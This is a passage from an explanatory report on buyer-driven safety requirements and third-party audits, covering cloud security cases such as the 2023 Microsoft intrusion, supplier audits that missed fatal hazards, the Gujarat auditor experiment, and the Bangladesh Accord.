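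In 2007 the White House budget office told all federal agencies to adopt a similar standard configuration for Windows XP and Vista, and to require software suppliers to certify that their programs worked with it. That mattered because many programs at the time ran only if the user had full control over the computer, and that control also helps an attacker who tricks the user into running something malicious.

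### The 2023 intrusion and the logs that cost extra

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the supplier issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge passes. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

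The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". In 2016, Microsoft created the signing key that the intruders later used. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but did not. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after doing so caused a large outage, and had not automated the process. The key was only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw meant that passes signed with it also opened business and government accounts.

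Other large cloud companies had better protections. Google, for instance, recorded many of the passes it issued in a database, so it could recognise any it had not issued, and replaced keys automatically where possible. The board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key and soon found that it had no evidence for this explanation. The board criticised it for leaving the statement uncorrected for more than six months. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key when the board finished its review.

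The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team had set up an alert based on a log of who opened which emails, and the alert went off on 16 June 2023. The department could see this log only because it paid for Microsoft's most expensive government licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence. When Microsoft told it about the break-in, Commerce could record activity from then on but could not see earlier activity, because Microsoft had not kept the data. British victims had the same problem.

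Microsoft's government cloud already had a FedRAMP authorisation. The board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently include sound management of keys and tokens. As with the coffee-pot standard that covered only the cord, an honest assessment against them could therefore miss the problem.

In July 2023 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that Microsoft would make the logs free for government and commercial customers from September. The change covered detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of data that Microsoft had reserved for customers on its top tier, The Record reports. The rollout to the government took longer than the announcement suggested. Microsoft first worked with a pilot group of agencies for about six months, according to a later CISA statement. It then opened the logs to every agency that used its audit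 tool, whatever its licence, and kept them for 180 days instead of 90.

CISA says it had been working with Microsoft on the logs for a year before the announcement. The embarrassment of the break-in probably persuaded Microsoft to make them free, although Microsoft's account, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, credits conversations with customers and CISA. Like the Air Force's settings, free logs were a specific request, and anyone could check whether Microsoft had complied. The logs probably cost Microsoft more than the settings did, since the company had been using them to sell expensive licences. Customers who had never asked for them benefited too.

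Beyond logging, the board recommended that CISA ask each major cloud company every year which protections it used and publish the answers, including refusals. It also recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations and hold special reviews after serious incidents. These measures would have given buyers a way to compare suppliers on the protections that mattered in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

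### An approval that reviewers did not believe in

FedRAMP had meanwhile been reviewing another Microsoft product, GCC High, a version of its office software for especially sensitive government data. In this case, the buyer asked for evidence after it had already bought the product.

The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 after its own review, as the rules allowed, and began using it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams that showed where data was encrypted as it moved between computers. ProPublica reports that the reviewers spent 480 hours on the review and never got the detail they wanted, even for email, the service they started with. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation and that no standard existed for the diagrams.

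In October 2023, after the intrusion, FedRAMP's director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft appealed to its government customers. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP. Her department had a stake in the outcome because it already depended on the product and she had approved it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there is no connection.

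A new team took up the review in 2024, examined two of the product's many services, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reviewers explained in their summary that refusing would affect agencies already using the product. Defence contractors used it too, and some feared for their contracts if FedRAMP refused.

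ProPublica's account relies on internal documents and mostly anonymous sources, several of whom had argued for a tougher line. Kratos, the firm that assessed the product for Microsoft, stands by its work and says Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required. But the reason for the decision is in FedRAMP's own summary. The government is probably the largest buyer of such services in the world, but by 2024 its switching costs were so high that refusing approval no longer seemed a real option. FedRAMP had more leverage in early 2020, before agencies moved their email to GCC High, but the rules let them deploy it while the review was under way.

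### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

Private buyers have similar problems. In April 2025 Opet, the head of information security at JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He wrote that attacks or failures at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to act quickly, and that it had cut some compromised suppliers off from its systems. He blamed fierce competition for making software companies rush out new features before they are secure.

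Opet asks suppliers to provide continuous evidence that their protections work, "not simply relying on annual compliance checks". He doesn't name SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, but both depend on periodic audits. A SOC 2 Type II report that covers January to December might reach a customer the following March, and would not cover a mistake the supplier made that February.

His other concern is how modern software connects to a customer's systems. He gives the example of an AI tool that organises calendars and has standing permission to read a company's email. An attacker who breaks into the tool's maker can then read that email. The connection would be dangerous even if the supplier passed its own audit and the customer guarded its network well.

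The letter states no deadline or penalty, so it is closer to advice than to a buyer-driven norm. Opet also admits that companies often have little choice, because suppliers increasingly offer software only as an online service and a few suppliers dominate. He urges other buyers to reject risky connections until something better is available, which would put more pressure on suppliers than JPMorgan could alone. The bank also imposes its own conditions. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists changes to the security controls it expects of suppliers, which the bank revised in December 2025.

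## Why have audits for buyers missed fatal dangers, and what corrected them?

Auditors have approved food and clothing suppliers whose products or buildings later killed people, sometimes within weeks. The supplier usually chose or paid the auditor, and the audit often left out the fatal danger. An experiment in India found that auditors report more truthfully when the firm they inspect neither picks nor pays them. Even after an accurate report, someone still has to make the repairs. In 2013, clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh signed a binding contract to get unsafe factories repaired or stop buying from them.

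### A peanut plant and a melon farm

A salmonella outbreak that spread across the United States in late 2008 made at least 691 people ill, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), and officials blamed it for at least nine deaths. They traced it to Peanut Corporation of America, which made peanut butter and paste for other food companies.

The company chose and paid its own auditor, AIB. In March 2008 AIB gave its Georgia plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, and a month later a second firm, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100, according to Food Engineering. Both auditors had noticed mould and a lack of leadership in quality control, but deducted few points for them. AIB also rated the company's Texas plant "superior" that summer, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009), and officials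 later found salmonella there too. In a statement carried by SooToday, Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the inquiry, described rainwater dripping into the processing area and dead mice above a false ceiling.

The company also shipped contaminated products with a false purity certificate it had made itself, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Peanut Executive Takes the Fifth*. Auditors who rely on a supplier's paperwork will struggle to detect this kind of forgery.

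In 2002, Nestlé's own inspectors found that the Georgia plant had no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, and they saw rodent droppings and insects. They found similar problems at the Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Kellogg did buy from it, and Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that it had relied on third-party audits, suppliers' certificates, some testing of its own, and its own assessments of risky ingredients.

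Kellogg had good reason to check, because the recall cost it $65 million to $70 million, but it seems to have trusted weak evidence. Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* puts the price of AIB's standard audit at about $1,000, against $20,000 to $30,000 for its most thorough one. Nestlé's findings would have helped, but Nestlé had no duty to share them with competitors. An oil company, by contrast, could look up a tanker in the shared database and see what earlier inspectors had found. The co-owner of a small grocery chain that had sold the peanut products told Congress that companies like hers could not afford their own audits, and asked for a system that would alert them when someone found contamination.

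In 2011, Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, sold cantaloupes contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. By January 2012 the outbreak had killed 30 people and infected 146, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). A large retailer had given the farm's distributor a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm hired one of them, Primus Labs. Primus subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety, whose auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed on 25 July 2011 and scored it 96%, a "superior" rating.

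The auditor noted on the front page of his audit that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later named this as a probable cause of the contamination. He took no points off because the FDA recommended disinfectant but did not require it. Bio Food Safety's president told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" while regulations are law.

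That president had audited the shed a year earlier, when the farm still used chlorine. The farm's owners say he advised them to replace their cooling equipment, and they bought machinery that had previously processed potatoes. The FDA named this equipment as another probable cause. The president said he could not remember whether he gave any advice. He had also worked for the farm as a consultant before the audit.

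### Two garment factories

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed about 260 workers. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. *Liability of Social Auditors in the Textile Industry* (Terwindt and Saage-Maass, 2016) reports that KiK commissioned four audits between 2007 and 2011, and that only the first found failures in fire safety. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says auditors kept returning until they had no fire-safety findings left.

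The owners also sought a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. The Italian company RINA, which had certified the Erika, issued it on 20 August 2012, three weeks before the fire. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* reports that RINA's own staff never visited the factory, because RINA left the inspection to a local firm the scheme had not accredited. A federal inquiry found that the factory had no fire alarms, that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and that the owners had built a wooden mezzanine illegally.

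RINA says the factory met the standard when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire. Some things could have changed in that time, and one worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on audit days. But the permanently locked exits and the illegal floor are unlikely to have been recent changes. A Karachi court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but the locked exits would help explain why so many people died, whoever started the fire.

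On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building outside Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people, most of them garment workers. A developer had built it for shops and offices in 2006, on a former pond, and later added floors. It wasn't strong enough for the weight and vibration of sewing machines and generators. Officials had ordered everyone out the day before, after cracks appeared in the columns. Managers told workers to return to finish an order of 24,000 pairs of jeans, according to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*.

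The jeans were for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) uses Canadian court records to describe Loblaw's checks on New Wave, a supplier in the building. Loblaw hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas in 2011 and chose its "basic" audit, for which the factory paid $1,200. An audit that also checked the building's structure cost $2,000 more. Loblaw bought from 73 factories in Bangladesh, so adding that check once at each would have cost $146,000, or about one cent for each of the 13.5 million garments it imported from the country between 2007 and 2013.

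The basic audits did find warning signs. In 2011 the auditors photographed floors that jutted out over the original building and noted that a seventh storey was going up. Across two audits they recorded 30 breaches of Loblaw's code, including a missing factory licence, and neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on them. Loblaw then moved the work to another auditing firm, whose first visit to New Wave was due on the day the building collapsed.

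A second auditor, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had inspected another factory in Rana Plaza for a buyer a few months earlier. Its auditors called the building's construction good, according to *More for show than safety*, a page by ECCHR, a human rights group that has campaigned against the company. TÜV Rheinland answered that the system it used did not cover fire or building safety, Human Rights Watch (2018) reports.

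### Why the auditors missed the danger

Suppliers often paid their own auditors, so an auditor who failed a factory risked losing its business to a more lenient competitor. Terwindt and Saage-Maass argue that neither the buyer nor the supplier should pay for audits. Primus passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of the suppliers it audited in each year from 2008 to 2010. If 10 of every 100 farms were dangerous and only two failed, at least eight dangerous farms would have a passing grade to show buyers. A high pass rate might just mean that most farms are clean, but then buyers wouldn't learn much from the audit either.

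KiK commissioned its own audits of Ali Enterprises and still missed the danger, so payment by suppliers can't be the only reason audits fail. A buyer that wants cheap clothes quickly may not want to hear that its supplier is unsafe.

Audits often excluded problems that would have been expensive to find or fix. Auditors at Rana Plaza checked working hours and records. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman admitted that its audits did not cover structural integrity and said this had exposed workers to an unacceptable risk. The melon auditor checked legal requirements. SOC 2 audits of software companies have a similar gap, because the supplier decides which systems the auditor examines.

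The law can favor auditors that agree to inspect less. Survivors and relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, and the courts dismissed the case. The appeal judges held that the auditor had no duty to the workers to check the building's structure because it had never agreed to do so, according to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*. A firm that had offered a fuller inspection would have been more exposed to liability. The first judge also thought that Loblaw had little control over New Wave. Doorey finds this hard to accept, since Loblaw placed about half of New Wave's orders and could have withdrawn them.

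Managers usually know when an auditor is coming, so they can tidy up, coach workers and prepare false records. Survivors of the Karachi fire said managers had threatened to dismiss workers who did not lie to auditors. Terwindt and Saage-Maass cite a finding by the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, that 40% of suppliers had fake wage records. Surprise visits are an obvious remedy, but the Fair Wear Foundation, which monitors clothing suppliers together with unions and campaigners, still announces its visits because it wants a good working relationship with the factory.

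Buyers also asked for safety while pressing suppliers for lower prices and faster delivery. A factory with a tight deadline loses money every hour it stands empty, and one that sells at the lowest price has little left for repairs. Campaigners and victims' lawyers, who have an interest in blaming the brands, make this argument most often, but the order for workers to return to Rana Plaza is consistent with it.

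Accurate audit findings were useless when nobody acted on them. Auditors had warned about fire precautions at Tazreen Fashions, a factory near Dhaka, before a fire there killed 112 workers in November 2012. The melon farm's distributor could not recall any buyer asking a grower to fix a problem after the grower had passed an audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court ruling had required many of the state's polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that changed this arrangement.

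The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. For this group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

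The remaining plants carried on as before. The researchers also sent technicians to those plants, to learn how much they really polluted.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke, while the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that passed. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the normal spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

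Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the new rules almost certainly caused the improvement. But they changed all the rules at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed, such as the central fund or the repeat measurements. The audits also went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. A buyer who only wants a clean report for its files might not act on a more accurate one. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its ordinary audit rules.

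### How auditors' training and ties affect what they find

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out for buyers in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported fewer breaches when they had inspected the same factory before, when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

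This study was observational. An auditing company may send its best-trained people to the factories that worry it most, which would make training look more useful than it is. A factory may also have fixed its problems by the time the same auditor returns. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, and the result on repeat visits supports rotating auditors. Tanker inspectors already avoid visiting the same ship repeatedly.

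Auditors rarely face consequences for poor work. Terwindt and Armstrong (2019), in *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry*, found that the schemes that use auditors do little to supervise them or penalise bad audits. According to industriAll Europe, by 2021 victims had brought only two legal claims against firms that audit working conditions, over Karachi and Rana Plaza, and neither ended in liability. Victims also took RINA to mediation under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD records that RINA refused to sign the resulting settlement and that the Italian officials who ran the process could only recommend a "humanitarian gesture".

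Better auditing alone may not improve factory conditions. The Fair Wear Foundation sets standard fees for its auditors and has them interview workers away from the factory before the visit. Terwindt and Saage-Maass cite a study which found that the foundation's reports seemed to reflect factory conditions reliably, but that the system by itself did not improve those conditions.

### How clothing companies came to sign the Bangladesh Accord

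The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is a contract between clothing companies and trade unions. Its main ideas were several years old when Rana Plaza fell. Spectrum, another garment factory near Dhaka, had collapsed in 2005 and killed 65 workers. In 2010 unions and campaign groups drew up a list of demands for buyers, starting with a review of every multi-storey building that housed garment factories. Doorey recounts that most buyers lost interest once the publicity from a fire in December 2010 faded.

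By late 2012 two companies, the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, had signed an agreement that would take effect only if at least four more large buyers joined. None did, even after the Tazreen fire. Some of the largest retailers, including Walmart and Tesco, were backing a separate industry-led plan. The two sides had arranged to meet in Geneva on 29 April 2013, but Rana Plaza collapsed five days earlier. The unions issued a revised text on 5 May. Dozens of companies, including Loblaw, signed within weeks, and the total eventually passed 200.

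A brand that joined early would have paid for repairs while its competitors did not. The collapse put every brand under pressure at once, and a shared contract assured each that its rivals would bear similar costs.

### How the Accord worked

The Accord differed from ordinary audits at almost every step:

1. **Contract.** Companies signed with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and with Bangladeshi unions. A committee with equal numbers from companies and unions ran the scheme, and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, supplied a neutral chair. The companies paid for it according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
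2. **Inspection.** The Accord employed its own chief safety inspector. Engineers checked the structure, wiring and fire protection of every factory that supplied a member, about 1,600 in all. These were the dangers the earlier audits had left out.
3. **Publication.** The Accord published each factory's report and its progress on repairs. Workers, journalists and other buyers could see which hazards remained.
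4. **Money for repairs.** Each company had to make sure that its suppliers could afford the work, for example through better prices, loans or direct payment. Members also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years, so owners had some assurance that the investment would pay off.
5. **Exclusion.** If a factory refused to make repairs, every member had to stop buying from it after a series of warnings.
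6. **Arbitration.** A union could take a company that broke its promises to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's own country could enforce the award.

The unions used arbitration twice, both times in 2016 and each time against a brand whose name remains confidential. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

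The Accord's power to exclude factories gave it far more leverage than a single customer would have. A factory that ignored only Loblaw might have replaced Loblaw's orders, but one that defied the Accord lost all its member customers at once. Accord members had to act together, unlike the oil companies in the tanker scheme, which each decide for themselves whether to hire a ship.

### What it achieved

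Most factories missed their first repair deadlines. Owners had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections by 2018, and more than 90% by the time a local body took over in 2020. By the handover, the Accord had excluded more than a hundred factories. The Accord reported these figures itself, but the published reports made them easier to check than most such claims.

Bangladesh's export garment factories have not had another disaster on the scale of Tazreen or Rana Plaza since 2013. This is encouraging but far from proof, because such disasters are rare. Some of the credit may also belong to government inspectors and to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme set up by Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies. The Alliance gave unions less power, but when it closed in 2018 it reported that factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both schemes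 used shared inspections and excluded factories that refused to make repairs, so those features may have mattered more than arbitration, although competition between the two schemes could have pushed each to do better.

The Accord did not at first inspect boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed at least ten people. The Accord then started piloting boiler inspections, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. The same report says that TÜV Rheinland, which had also audited the factory, never mentioned the hazards that the Accord had already made public.

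The effects on pay and jobs are harder to establish. The government raised the minimum wage by 77% in December 2013, so wage changes after the collapse can't be attributed to the Accord alone. Labour scholar Mark Anner found that the prices buyers paid for clothing from Bangladesh fell by 13% in the years after Rana Plaza. Buyers were asking for expensive repairs while paying less for clothing, despite their promise to make repairs affordable. Kevin Grier, Towhid Mahmood and Benjamin Powell estimated that the industry ended up with fewer factories and jobs than it would otherwise have had. Some loss is almost inevitable if buyers drop the most dangerous factories. Whether the repairs justified that loss depends on how many lives they saved, which nobody has measured well.

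Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial of one part of the reforms in 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees made up of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. In a randomly chosen half of the factories, the Alliance trained the committees and checked that they were doing their job. More of these factories then complied with the law, and measures of safety improved slightly, mostly where management was already good. Boudreau found no sign that productivity, wages or employment suffered. The trial shows that buyers can get a neglected law enforced, though the safety gains were modest compared with what rewiring or strengthening a building could bring.

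### Objections about cost and sovereignty

Factory owners complained that foreign companies demanded the repairs and left them with most of the bill. The complaint has merit, because the contract let brands choose how to help and few paid for the work directly. A 2016 study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's private-lending arm estimated that repairs across the industry would cost about $930 million, roughly 3% of what Bangladesh earned from garment exports in a year. The industry as a whole could therefore afford them, but a small factory with thin margins and no access to cheap loans might not.

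Ministers and factory owners also objected that foreign brands and unions were doing the work of the Bangladeshi state. Supporters replied that engineers applied standards based on Bangladesh's own building code, that local unions had signed the Accord, and that companies may choose their suppliers. Supporters could also note that state inspectors had let people build and occupy Rana Plaza. In 2021 a fire at a juice factory near Dhaka, which the Accord did not cover, killed more than 50 people, many of them trapped behind a locked door.

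The objection still has some force, because an owner whom the Accord excluded could lose most of their export business through the decision of a body that no Bangladeshi voter had chosen. One excluded owner sued, and in 2018 judges in Dhaka ordered the Accord to close its local office. After appeals and negotiations, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners share its board equally. Owners now have a say in the scheme that inspects them, which gives it more legitimacy in Bangladesh but could make it harder to exclude an owner.

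The brands' legal obligations continue under a separate contract, the International Accord, which they first signed in 2021 and replaced with a longer agreement in November 2023. The 2023 agreement's three-year term ends in October 2026, and it provides for a three-year extension. The Council still inspects the Bangladeshi factories. In 2023 the brands and unions extended the system to Pakistan, more than ten years after the Karachi fire.

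## Which conditions made buyer pressure effective?

The Bangladesh Accord changed so many things at once that we can't tell from its success which changes mattered. Other cases help narrow this down. Suppliers mostly did what customers asked when refusing would have meant losing business they could not replace. They became safer only if the buyer also had something to lose from an accident and someone could check for the danger. The North American car industry is a useful test because researchers there counted the suppliers who ignored their customers as well as those who obeyed.

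### Which suppliers obeyed the car makers

In 1999 General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler told their direct suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, by 2003. *Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2009) studied which suppliers complied, following 3,152 plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico from 2000 to 2003. An earlier version, *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (2007), reports that only 861 of the plants, or 27%, were certified by June 2003.

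Certification cost from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a large one, not counting any changes to the factory itself. To find out which suppliers thought this worth paying, Delmas and Montiel estimated each plant's probability of certification in each year from its characteristics a year earlier, including its products, customers, age, size and location. Using the earlier year makes it less likely that certification caused those characteristics.

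Plants that assembled parts for particular car models, such as seats or brakes, had a 30% probability of certification in 2002, compared with 23% for plants that made general products such as steel or paint. Delmas and Montiel theorised that specialised plants might be more likely to certify because their equipment is hard to use for anything else, so they can't easily replace a car maker that drops them. But they might also be less likely to certify, because the car maker already knows them well and learns little from a certificate. Dependence on the car maker seems to have mattered more. Plants were less likely to certify if many other suppliers made the same parts or, less clearly, if many of their customers were outside the car industry.

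Plants whose parent company was no more than six years old had a 44% probability of certification, compared with 25% for the rest. A new company has no track record, so a certificate is one of the few things it can show a customer. The company may also find the standard easier to adopt, because it has fewer routines to change. These companies owned only about 5% of the plants.

Plants with Japanese headquarters were also more likely to certify. Japan had 13,416 ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2003 and the United States had 3,553, so Japanese parent companies probably brought a familiar practice with them. Customers may also want more reassurance from a foreign firm that they find harder to judge.

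The odds of certification were about 2.7 times as high for American plants that had to report their emissions to the government's public Toxics Release Inventory as for other plants, after allowing for size. The reports make a plant's pollution visible to campaigners and regulators, and a certificate helps the plant show that it is addressing the problem. Customer pressure may not explain this result, since the plants may have been trying to please their neighbours. Young, specialised plants with Japanese headquarters, a quality certificate and a duty to report had a 66% probability of certification, compared with 14% for plants with none of these characteristics.

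Selling to the three car makers made no significant difference to certification, but the comparison group was small because about nine in ten plants sold to them. Some of the others supplied Toyota, which gave preference to certified firms. The study therefore can't show how many plants would have sought a certificate if no buyer had asked for one. Still, most suppliers did not comply on time with a demand from three of the world's largest manufacturers.

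The penalty was probably too weak. A Ford supplier that missed the deadline lost its preferred status, which put future orders at risk, but it could still sell to Ford. Delmas and Montiel suspect that suppliers did not find the threat credible. They add that some suppliers may have certified after 2003.

The car makers had more success with QS 9000, a quality standard they had written themselves. About 62% of the plants had adopted it, and the car makers had previously punished suppliers that lacked a quality certificate. They also had more at stake in quality, because a faulty brake leads to a recall, while pollution from a brake factory costs the car maker very little. The comparison isn't quite fair, since suppliers had five more years to adopt QS 9000, which dates from 1994.

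None of these figures measures pollution. ISO 14001 requires a plant to set environmental goals and track its progress, but it sets no limit on emissions beyond requiring a commitment to obey the law, so even full compliance with the car makers' demand might have left the air no cleaner. Delmas and Toffel (2008), in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, noted that researchers still disagreed about whether the standard worked.

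Dependence can also make a buyer's threat less believable. Simpson, Power and Samson (2007), in *Greening the automotive supply chain*, surveyed Australian makers of car components in 2004. Suppliers responded more to a customer's environmental requirements when the relationship involved more specialised investment, such as equipment useful only for that customer. But those suppliers were also less likely to believe the customer would penalise them for falling short. They may have been right, because a customer that drops a specialised supplier also loses the benefit of that investment. The sample was small and the suppliers described their own behaviour, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

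### The cases side by side

Mayer and Gereffi (2010), in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, expect private rules to flourish only in a limited set of circumstances. They emphasise a large buyer's leverage over small suppliers, its brand, organised pressure from consumers or activists, and a match between its commercial interests and the social goal. The seven conditions in the table partly overlap with these, but separate the sources of leverage and give more weight to inspection.

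A buyer's loss includes lawsuits and damage to its reputation. An inspection is independent if the supplier does not choose the inspector, and shared if several buyers can use the result. Refusal has a real cost if the supplier would lose sales it could not easily replace. A requirement has legal backing if a court or regulator can enforce it or a similar requirement.

| Case | Buyer bears the loss | Buyers few or act together | Suppliers can be replaced | Danger can be inspected | Inspection independent and shared | Refusal has a real cost | Law stands behind it | Result |
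|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack in the Box and its beef suppliers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | Regular testing; supplier believes risk fell |
| Chemical customers and early Responsible Care | no | no | partly | partly | no | no | no | Pollution no lower; accidents perhaps fewer |
| Oil companies and tankers | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | Owners fix faults; effect on accidents unknown |
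| US military and charter airlines | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | Airlines accept inspection; effect on crashes unknown |
| Airlines' shared audit of partners | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | Audited airlines crash less, but may have been safer already |
| Alaska Airlines and Boeing | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no | yes | More inspectors in the factory; effect unknown |
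| US Air Force and Windows settings | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | partly | no | Microsoft supplied the settings |
| Companies that ask for SOC 2 reports | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | Audits common; effect on break-ins unknown |
| US agencies and Microsoft's GCC High | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | no | yes | Approved despite reviewers' doubts |
| Kellogg and Peanut Corporation of America | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | partly | Audits passed the plant; fatal outbreak |
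| Loblaw and Rana Plaza | partly | no | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | Audits left out the structure; building collapsed |
| Clothing brands and the Accord | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Over 90% of hazards fixed by 2020 |
| Car makers and ISO 14001 | no | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | 27% certified by the deadline |
| Gap before mid-2016 | partly | no | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | No improvement after a failed audit |
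| Gap after mid-2016 | partly | no | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | Failing factories 22 points likelier to pass next audit |

The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower. For example, tankers could be rated differently because owners that carry sanctioned oil lose almost nothing by refusing an inspection. Gap's two rows are the most informative pair because they differ in only one rating.

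### Conditions that look necessary

**Suppliers lose business if they refuse.** Gap, the American clothing retailer, inspected its suppliers' factories about once a year for more than 700 possible violations, including those involving overtime, pay and fire exits. A factory failed if its score, calculated by formula from the findings, fell below a fixed cut-off. Until mid-2016, failing factories received extra attention and technical help but were hardly more likely to lose Gap's orders than those that passed. After that, the managers who placed the orders warned failing factories that they could lose the business. Gap then dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed two audits in a row in 2017 and 2018, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*.

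*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) measured the effect of failing an audit under each policy, using data on 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. It compared factories just below the cut-off with those just above it. These factories are almost identical, so a difference between their next audits probably comes from the failing grade itself. Failing made almost no difference to the next audit before the threat, but afterwards it raised the chance of passing by 22 percentage points.

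This is strong evidence that the penalty mattered. The study's working paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), reports that the result also held for audits by Better Work, a programme run by two international agencies, so more lenient auditing by Gap can't explain it. But some factories may have learned to hide violations better. The method also provides little evidence about factories far below the cut-off, which might try harder or give up.

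Other researchers have argued that cooperation works better than threats. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of audits by one large auditing company and found that suppliers improved more when monitoring signalled a cooperative approach and the auditors were highly trained. This is compatible with the Gap result, because Gap kept offering technical help after it added the threat, and a factory that fears losing its orders has a reason to use that help.

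Buyers can drop a supplier for poor standards, but they seldom reward better ones. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* compared a clothing and equipment retailer's supplier audits with its orders. The retailer dropped factories with poor labour standards but did not give more orders to those that improved. If anything, orders rose where standards got worse. A factory whose customers buy this way has little commercial reason to do better than the minimum.

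**The buyer has something to lose.** American restaurant chains, which expected to be blamed for illness, demanded tests of their ground beef, while most grocery stores did not. The car makers' two standards show a similar difference.

The buyer's loss can be indirect. *The New Self-Governance* (2017), which compares six private schemes, includes the tuna industry's refusal to buy fish caught in ways that kill dolphins. Dolphin deaths don't directly cost a cannery money, but an angry public can stop buying its tuna. Star-Kist, the largest processor, adopted a dolphin-safe policy because it feared this reaction.

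Kellogg's recall shows that having something to lose is not enough to make a buyer's pressure effective. What the buyer stands to lose also determines which way it pushes. Southwest stood to lose money on simulator training, so it used its leverage over Boeing to avoid that training. A buyer with little at stake may still make a demand, as the car makers did with ISO 14001, but it has less reason to punish anyone who ignores the demand.

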